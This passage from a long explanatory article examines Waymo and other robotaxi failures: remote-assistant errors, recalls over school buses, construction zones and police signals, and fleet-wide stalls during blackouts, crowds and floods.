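3. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

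Six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed. Five were ordinary passenger vehicles whose drivers made the mistake without remote advice. The Waymo software initially did better than those drivers, because it stopped for the bus and sent a remote adviser the right question. It then passed the bus after the adviser answered incorrectly.

Markey's office says every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Zoox, for instance, told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Such a check can work well when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. But when a car requests help because its software cannot interpret a scene, it has no reliable interpretation to compare with the answer. In Austin, the car's sensors may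 have shown an open lane past the bus, which would make the advice look safe. This is only a plausible account, because the NTSB has not yet explained why the software accepted the answer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily a wrong answer can prevail. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus has active signals at 70 percent, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance is

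0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3 percent.

The agent's answer is now probably correct, but a 2.3 percent risk of driving past a loading school bus is far too high when the vehicle could wait a minute or so instead. If a second agent independently also said "No", the risk would fall to about 1 in 4,200. In practice it would fall less, because both agents might be looking at the same poor picture. If the sensors can detect the bus's stop arms, a simpler rule would be to wait until the arms have folded away, whatever the agent says.

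The wording of the question may also have contributed to the mistake. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so no one could tell from a "No" what the agent had got wrong. An agent who had to answer each part separately might have noticed the mistake.

Markey's office raised two other explanations, a slow connection and an agent without an American driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this case. It also seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this and other incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin, some of which had already led to a recall.

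One wrong answer doesn't show how often agents are wrong, and the same staff may have prevented many violations by correcting the software. Waymo says it logs every interaction, so it could estimate both the agents' error rate and the number of violations they prevented, but it has not published either.

### What the person at the desk lacks

An agent sees the scene through cameras and screens, and Shi and colleagues note that software may alter the sensor data before displaying it. Zoox's agents can hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up, while Motional's have no audio from the cabin. A driver can turn their head or open a window, and can feel a wheel climb a kerb or sink into grass, which an agent can only infer from the picture and the vehicle's data.

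The agent also joins partway through a trip, without the context that a driver would have built up. A Waymo agent answers within seconds, then may turn to an unrelated scene involving another car. A brief look is usually enough for an empty bag in the road, but if a resident is waving traffic back, the reason may be something that happened a minute earlier.

An agent faces no physical danger from a wrong answer. That could make people less careful, although the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin had their own safety at stake and still broke the law. Companies rely on supervision to keep agents careful. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. It also measures agents on accuracy and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to resolve a request. If managers put too much weight on speed, agents may answer before they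 have looked properly.

Kröger and Brettin describe a much harder job than answering one question. When an automated car is stranded, the operator may have to work out why it stopped, understand what is happening inside and outside it, check that the cause is gone and plan a way back into traffic. The operator may have to do this suddenly after a period with little to do, possibly late in a shift and with incomplete data. They consider errors likely under these conditions, though less so as operators gain experience. They base this on reasoning and earlier research, and did not measure operators' performance.

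Findings about people who steer a car by video may not apply to staff who answer yes-or-no questions. Companies have better evidence about the staff who answer questions. May Mobility regularly searches a database of past interactions for ones its staff could have handled better, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. None of the seven letters includes an error rate.

The companies' working arrangements suggest different views of how tiring the job is. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Tesla's agents typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts and must leave their workstations for lunch and each additional break. A suitable limit on working time probably depends on how many requests arrive per hour, which none of the companies disclosed.

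Working from a desk also has advantages. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and bans personal phones from the room where they work. A tired agent can log out and have the system send the next request to somebody else, which a tired driver alone on a motorway at night cannot do.

### How much the cars depend on people

Waymo says its remote agents advise the software, which does the driving. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the remote assistance programme. The auditors visited a centre for several days and, Waymo says, confirmed that its practices followed the industry's own guidelines. Such an audit can show that staff follow their training and don't steer the cars, but not how often their answers are right or how many trips would fail without them.

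The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* defends the practice and calls some of the coverage alarmist, since nobody in a remote centre is driving the cars. It also quotes Waymo's statement that its staff "can influence the Waymo Driver's path". Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that this kind of influence makes them remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The Austin agent did not steer the car, but it drove past the bus after the agent answered.

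Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, is more concerned about the secrecy. According to Futurism, she told WIRED that companies have an incentive to hide their remote operations because the truth would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She said that people would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are if they understood how often assistants were involved.

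Waymo could be right about who controls its cars even if Cummings is right about how much they depend on people. The ADS may do all the steering and braking and still need human help to complete many of its trips. The companies could settle how much help the cars need by disclosing the numbers. Their refusal makes her suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, since they may have commercial reasons for keeping the numbers from competitors.

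However, a low rate of requests would not necessarily mean a safer car. A company could lower the rate by making its software send questions less readily, but the software would then act on more of its own wrong guesses. In Austin, sending the question was the right response. More useful figures would include how often answers change what a car does, how often the answers are wrong, and how long cars block traffic while waiting for them.

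Regulators have begun to consider rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and says he is working on legislation. In July 2026, the agency began updating its guidance on automated vehicles and opened a public docket that covers remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). In Washington, D.C., a revised bill from November would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to vehicles, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. To choose a sensible ratio, officials would need to know how often each company's cars request help and how long each request takes. One agent could be ample for 43 cars if each car requests help once a day, but not enough if each does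 so every ten minutes and an answer takes 20 seconds.

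## Police officers, school buses and roadworks

Remote staff can help only when a car sends a request, and a car that has misread a scene may not send one. This risk is high where a police officer, school bus or road crew briefly overrides the normal rules with hand signals, a folding sign or cones. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls over such scenes: one for school buses, two for closed freeway lanes and one for officers directing traffic.

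Waymo owns the whole fleet and updates its software wirelessly, so these recalls did not send cars to a garage. A recall may even be filed after the repair. American law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if every vehicle already has the fix, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The article covers an earlier case in which the software sometimes failed to detect chains and gates. Waymo had updated all 1,212 cars months before it filed the recall.

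### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it halted at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports, based on Waymo's filing, that passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

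The car recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it stopped following the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. As well as keeping track of hidden objects, such as a cyclist behind a lorry, the software had to keep track of whether the officer's order still applied.

Programmers could write the rule so that the car stays stopped while an officer is signalling it to stop, or so that it stays stopped until an officer signals it to go. The car behaves the same way under both rules as long as the officer is in view, so a test with a clear line of sight would not reveal the difference. The crash fits the first rule, although Waymo has not published the code.

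The second rule is safer but needs an exception, because officers don't always wave the last car through. They may get into a patrol car and leave once the traffic lights are working again. A human driver notices and drives on, but a car waiting for a "go" signal might block the junction until a remote agent released it.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That was almost six months after the crash. The company filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic.

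### Stopping for a school bus, then driving off

Drivers in the United States generally have to wait for a stopped school bus until its red lights are off and its stop arm has folded back. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often correctly slowed or stopped, but then drove on too soon.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

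Drivers should let buses through, and they should also wait while children cross. These rules don't conflict for a human driver, who knows that a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move. Waymo's software wrongly judged that the bus was about to move, and then prioritized letting it through over waiting for children to cross.

NHTSA began investigating after an incident in Atlanta that looked different. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

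Waymo points out that nobody was hit, and that the cars' sensors were working normally as they passed the buses. Working sensors reduce the risk, but they cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus. A car at 40 km/h needs nearly 8 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard the instant a child appears. The law makes drivers wait so that nobody has to rely on such a stop. In one Austin incident, a car drove past "while the student was still in the road", according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

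Waymo traced its first known case to 22 September 2025. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined because it believed the fix was sufficient.

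### Did the school bus fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

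Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter and further updates had stopped them by spring. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that the query is not a finding against the company and that the total number of incidents is not public.

Readers can infer little about the rate from "most" without the total number of incidents and their dates. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27, then 60 percent would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had halved. Because the fleet grew, the rate per car would have fallen by more than half. But Waymo had told regulators that the update addressed the fault, so even a halved rate would be disappointing.

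Waymo's measure has a different weakness, because a car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera records the violation and somebody follows it up. The September case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never led to a citation. Schools also close for much of the summer, which reduces the number of school days since March.

The later incidents may not all have had the same cause. On 12 January in Austin, a car stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A fix to the car's priorities would not have prevented that. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's plan to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". If the causes differ, Waymo may have fixed the original fault while its cars still fail to stop properly for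 school buses for other reasons.

### Between the cones

Road crews close freeway lanes with signs and cones, often at night, and the layout may change before morning. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how it identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. These incidents led to the recall of 3,871 cars in June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

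Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that entered a construction zone that month. He told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The couple understood the scene better than the software did, but as passengers they had no role in driving.

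Waymo gave two possible reasons for the errors. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. A simplified planning program shows how these faults interact. Many such programs assign a cost to each path the car could take and choose the cheapest. If *p* is the estimated chance that a lane is closed, *C* the cost of entering a closed lane and *H* the cost of staying where it is, perhaps beside a merging lorry, the car changes lanes when

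*p* × *C* < *H*.

If *C* is 100 and *H* is 30, both invented values, the car enters the lane unless it estimates the chance of a closure, *p*, at 30 percent or more. It can enter wrongly because it underestimates *p*, a failure of recognition, or because *C* is too low compared with *H*, a failure of ranking.

Engineers could raise *C* to 1,000, so that a 3 percent chance of a closure would be enough to keep the car out of a lane. But the car would also avoid open lanes because of a stray cone on the verge, and might brake sharply in fast traffic when it had no other lane to use. Better recognition reduces both kinds of error, but is harder to achieve than raising *C*.

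The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and four days later every driverless car had the new software.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company said none caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

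California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers testing as well as passenger service. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The interim remedy is to keep them off freeways while Waymo works on the software.

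### The patrol car across the lanes

The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that route too.

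The motoring journalist Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California. He did not know the rule, but he slowed down because he guessed that a police officer swerving across the road with lights on wanted drivers to slow. He also points out that the main danger of misreading a traffic break is that people may be working on a stretch of road they believe the police have cleared.

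Neither Waymo nor the DMV has explained publicly how the software interpreted the patrol cars. It may have treated them as slow, erratic vehicles, which it is often right to overtake. According to the recall report it submitted on 2 July, Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars detect that they may be in a construction zone. A traffic break usually happens some distance before the crash or roadworks, so that improvement might not have applied.

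### Making way for an ambulance

A car that stops correctly can still block an emergency vehicle. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a driverless car blocked an ambulance. Drivers in an ambulance's way may have to edge past a red light, mount a kerb or reverse towards the car behind. They also have to work out where the ambulance is heading, which may be into a side street or through the gap they were about to use.

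The ambulance case makes the school bus fault easier to understand. A car needs some rule about getting out of the way, and in the school bus cases such a rule led cars to drive past children. Staying put should take priority at a stopped bus, but moving usually should in front of an ambulance, so no fixed order of the two rules works for both. The software has to recognise which situation it is in before it can choose. This does not show that the school bus fix contributed to the blockage in Austin.

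In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. A fleet that covers several million miles a week will constantly encounter ambulances at work. Ambulances and police cordons are predictable enough that regulators can reasonably expect a company to prepare for them before its service opens, although they might forgive a company for learning about a freak event from its first failure. Some states have begun to write their own rules on the subject.

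### Reading a gesture

Traffic signs have standard shapes and colours so that people can recognise them quickly, which also makes them easier for software to learn. Police officers' signals vary with the officer, the weather and what the officer is holding. An officer may hold up a flat palm to stop one lane while waving another through with the other hand.

Software that interprets a police officer's signals typically has to detect a person, recognise that the person has authority, identify the movement, work out whom it is meant for and choose a response. If each of these five steps is right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 90 percent of the time. To get 99 percent of scenes right, each step would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, because glare or rain can spoil several steps at once, but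 good results on one step still don't guarantee a good result at the junction.

Scarce examples make each step harder. Suppose one in 10,000 training clips shows an officer directing traffic. A program that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.01 percent of its average score, so ordinary training does little to correct those errors. Developers can show the program the rare clips more often, but it may then memorize them without learning to interpret officers' gestures in general. They can also create new clips in simulation, though simulated officers may gesture more neatly than real ones.

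One common approach to recognising gestures reduces a person to a moving stick figure, made up of the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. This removes irrelevant details such as the colour of a jacket, so the software can learn a waving motion from fewer examples. It also removes useful information, such as an officer's uniform and the direction of their gaze, which other parts of the system have to detect.

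Vision-language models could help automated cars interpret a scene. Developers train them on large collections of images and text, so they may have learned what police officers, cones and ambulances are for without many examples from car cameras. Such a model might identify that a patrol car is holding back traffic, even if no programmer had written a rule for traffic breaks. But large models can take a second or more to answer, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second. They can also give fluent but wrong descriptions. They are therefore better suited to providing information to a faster driving program than to replacing it.

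Shared maps of closures spare the car much of the work of interpreting roadworks on the spot. A road agency publishes the time and place of planned work in a standard digital format, and the car takes a route that avoids it. The map can be wrong because crews start late, finish early or close an extra lane, and a car that relied on the map alone would drive into a closure missing from it. Cars can also report cones to each other, so that the first to meet a closure warns the rest.

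The published accounts of Waymo's errors suggest which of these measures might have helped.

| Incident | Shared closure map | Better recognition | Better memory or ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer hidden by traffic, May 2026 | No | Little, because the car had already obeyed the signal | Yes, by remembering the order |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No | Yes, of what the bus was about to do | Yes, by staying stopped |
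| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Yes, because the work was planned | Yes, of the closure signs | Unclear |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Only if the map was up to date | Yes, of the cones | Yes, by ranking the closure higher |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | No, because the roadblock moves | Yes, of what the police were doing | Unclear |

Gesture recognition would probably have changed none of these outcomes, although it is the most obvious remedy for a car that responds wrongly to a police officer. Only one case involved a hand signal, and the car interpreted it correctly.

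### How often, and compared with whom?

Waymo has said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). The company attributed 12 citations to the original fault, all within about seven weeks. That would be about one citation per 1,200 encounters if there were 2,000 encounters a week, or one per 5,000 if there were 9,000. The true rate of violations must have been higher, since Austin alone documented 19 by late November. In its investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed for a proper estimate.

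Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as five did in the NTSB's account of 12 January. One incident can't show how often people do this, particularly one that investigators selected because a Waymo was involved, and nobody has published how many drivers there waited properly. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people commit this offence before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures.

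The data on closed lanes are thinner. Waymo's fleet was probably driving 5 to 6 million miles a week in October and early November, so eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3 million miles. Most of those miles were probably on city streets. If a tenth were on freeways, the rate would be about one per 300,000 freeway miles. The share of closures that cars handled correctly would be a better measure, but Waymo has not released it. People also drive into closed lanes when they are drunk, lost or following the car in front, but there is no comparable count for them.

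The errors also cluster. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Cars with identical software are likely to repeat a mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver may well read a line of cones correctly after the previous driver misread it. A crew could therefore face several intrusions in one shift even if the average rate is low.

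Crash statistics largely miss these problems. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. None of the reported closed-lane incidents ended in a collision, so that rate could keep falling even if Waymo's cars keep entering lanes where people are working.

### One update for thousands of cars

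A software update can improve every car in a fleet, whereas a motorist who learns to wait for a school bus improves only their own driving. Waymo installed its school bus update on 3,067 cars in 12 days and its June construction update on the whole driverless fleet in 13 days. No public campaign could change the habits of several thousand drivers that quickly, and drivers can still lapse when they are tired or late, which software does not.

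Updates can spread faults just as efficiently. The features that kept cars out of a bus's way were in the software before August 2025 but didn't cause this behaviour until engineers changed a different part, which predicts what other road users will do. The new release went to the whole fleet. Developers guard against such faults by testing each new version on recorded and simulated scenes that earlier versions handled well. These tests can miss a fault if they leave out the situation that exposes it, such as a long wait beside a school bus.

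Repairs are also hard to verify. If cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week, one week without a violation shows with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the company checks every encounter. Closures are rarer and vary more. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the incidents in its November recall began 14 weeks later, on 1 October, so a repair could have seemed successful all summer.

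The repairs have had mixed results. The June construction update did not fix the problem, and the DMV said the November incidents happened despite the corrective action after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It is now up to NHTSA to determine whether the school bus update worked. The hand-signal update has been in every car only since 6 November, too recently to judge it. Waymo describes the latest recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Repeated correction is a normal part of developing software, but road workers and schoolchildren bear some of the risk between versions.

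Restricting where or when the cars drive is less elegant than fixing the software, but it works immediately. Waymo refused to do this around Austin's schools in 2025 and did it on freeways a year later. If Waymo had paused for a few hours each school day, it would have lost some rides but removed the risk while it checked whether its software update was enough.

Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before they can return to California's freeways. Waymo told CBS News that it will continue testing on freeways in the meantime with specialists behind the wheel.

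## Power cuts, evacuations and other citywide emergencies

A misread road closure usually involves a handful of cars, such as the seven that drove into construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026. A power cut, flood or fire can change the conditions for every car in a city at once. It also increases demand for the remote staff, mobile networks, tow trucks and emergency crews that would normally deal with a stranded car.

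### Failing separately and failing together

When the traffic lights go out across a city, thousands of drivers decide separately what to do. Some wait too long, some push through and others take a side street, but a driver who hesitates in one district doesn't make drivers across town hesitate. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, a network and a pool of remote staff, so one cause can stop many of them together, which engineers call a correlated failure.

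A fleet's average failure rate doesn't show whether its cars will stall at a rate of about one a day, which a city can easily cope with, or all in one evening, which it can't. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, so one stalls per day on average. If the cars fail independently, the chance that ten or more stall on the same day is about one in 9 million. If they fail only through a shared fault, all 1,000 stall together about once every three years, and none stalls in between.

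Human drivers sometimes fail at the same time too. Hundreds can skid on black ice on the same morning, and in an evacuation drivers may all choose the same road. But they differ in skill, patience and local knowledge, so some usually find a way through and others can follow them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for their answer. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages.

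At a state hearing in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews). He declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator some figures. The city responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and 911 records. The timeline combines the two filings.

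| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go out |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
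| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and message robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is completely blocking Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, by the regulator's definition, needed outside help. That is about two stops per car, not more than 1,500 stalled cars, as some accounts reported. The stops add up to at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transport authority, notes that Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic when city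 supervisors asked at a hearing on 2 March 2026.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents and believes its records missed others.

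Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most encounters ended well. Those that went wrong often involved several cars in one place. Six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymos blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

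#### On hold

While cars waited for remote agents, 911 dispatchers were trying to reach Waymo through its phone line for first responders. They called 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The others averaged about three and a half minutes, which is reasonable for arranging a tow but a long time for an ambulance crew to wait. The dispatchers were already busier than usual, with 3,978 emergency calls that day compared with an average of 2,785.

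Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself, texting co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana to demand a halt to the service, according to GSMinfo. He had needed to step in before, when dispatchers called the line five times on a June afternoon in 2025 without getting an effective response.

The roboticist Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended rides as soon as its cars had trouble. At the hearing, Waymo's staff explained that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

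The timing supports Koopman. Waymo was already sending some cars back at 3 pm, two hours before requests surged. When it suspended rides, the cars still had to get off the streets, and many may have had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot. That would help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

### How the queue formed

A short formula gives the number of agents that a fleet keeps busy:

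busy agents = requests per hour × handling time in hours.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in early 2026. It doesn't publish its request rate, so the request rate and answer time here are assumptions. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, the fleet keeps about 17 agents busy (3,000 × 20/3,600). Requests could rise to 4.2 times that rate before all 70 were busy.

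Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a blackout while the other 2,200 operate as before. An agent may need longer to judge a dark, crowded junction, so the table also includes a case where each blackout request takes a minute.

| Requests per hour from each car in the blackout | Agents needed at 20 seconds per answer | Agents needed if blackout answers take 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 26 |
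| 4 | 30 | 66 |
| 5 | 34 | 79 |
| 10 | 57 | 146 |
| 13 | 70 | 186 |
| 20 | 101 | 279 |

The queue keeps growing once requests arrive faster than the 70 agents can answer them. If each answer takes 20 seconds, this happens when each car in the blackout sends more than 13 requests an hour, or one about every four and a half minutes. If each answer takes a minute, one request per car every 14 minutes is enough.

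In the formula, the queue then grows without limit. In practice, a car sends no new requests while it waits for an answer, so the queue levels off once enough cars are standing still. Suppose each of the 800 cars drives for six minutes between requests and each answer takes a minute. After dealing with the rest of the fleet, the 70 agents can answer about 58 blackout requests a minute. Each car then spends six minutes driving, seven waiting for an agent and one getting an answer, so about 400 cars are waiting for an agent at any moment. If every city shares the same agents, a car in Phoenix may have to wait behind those 400.

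The real numbers were probably smaller, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at once and many crossed dark signals without help. But the calculation leaves out the congestion caused by stopped cars, which can lead to more requests from other cars.

Adding staff helps only if the cars can connect to them. A Waymo spokesperson attributed some of the delay to the outage's effect on "local connectivity", according to what appears to be a local news report reposted by LightSource. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow responses to the volume of requests and did not mention the network.

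### Wuhan, fireworks and floods

The largest known robotaxi stoppage outside the United States happened when there was no emergency in the city. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

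A traffic police officer said in a video cited by GDN Online that at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Baidu had more than 500 in the city, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me*. Both figures are minimums, so the share of the fleet that failed is unclear. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some halted in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

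Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). China then suspended new licences for automated vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In San Francisco, the cars behaved as designed but remote staff could not keep up. The Wuhan outage seems to have come from a failure in the system itself, so faster answers from remote staff might not have helped.

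Crowds can also immobilise a fleet. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). Others stalled in the gridlock afterwards, and several ran out of charge, according to *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (The Next Web, 2026). Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, but a driver whose battery was running low could have parked before it ran out and continued on foot.

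In a flood, a driverless car can fail by driving into the water or by stopping and blocking the road. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It later paused service in Atlanta when another did the same, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November, its cars in San Francisco stopped and blocked streets during heavy rain. Waymo said it had reduced its fleet before the storm, but it still had to pause the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

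Five days later the company stopped earlier, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of further storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so there was little reason to keep empty cars on the road. Human drivers are harder to keep off the road during a storm. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into floodwater, a risk that a fleet avoids by staying at its depot.

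### Driving out of a fire or flood

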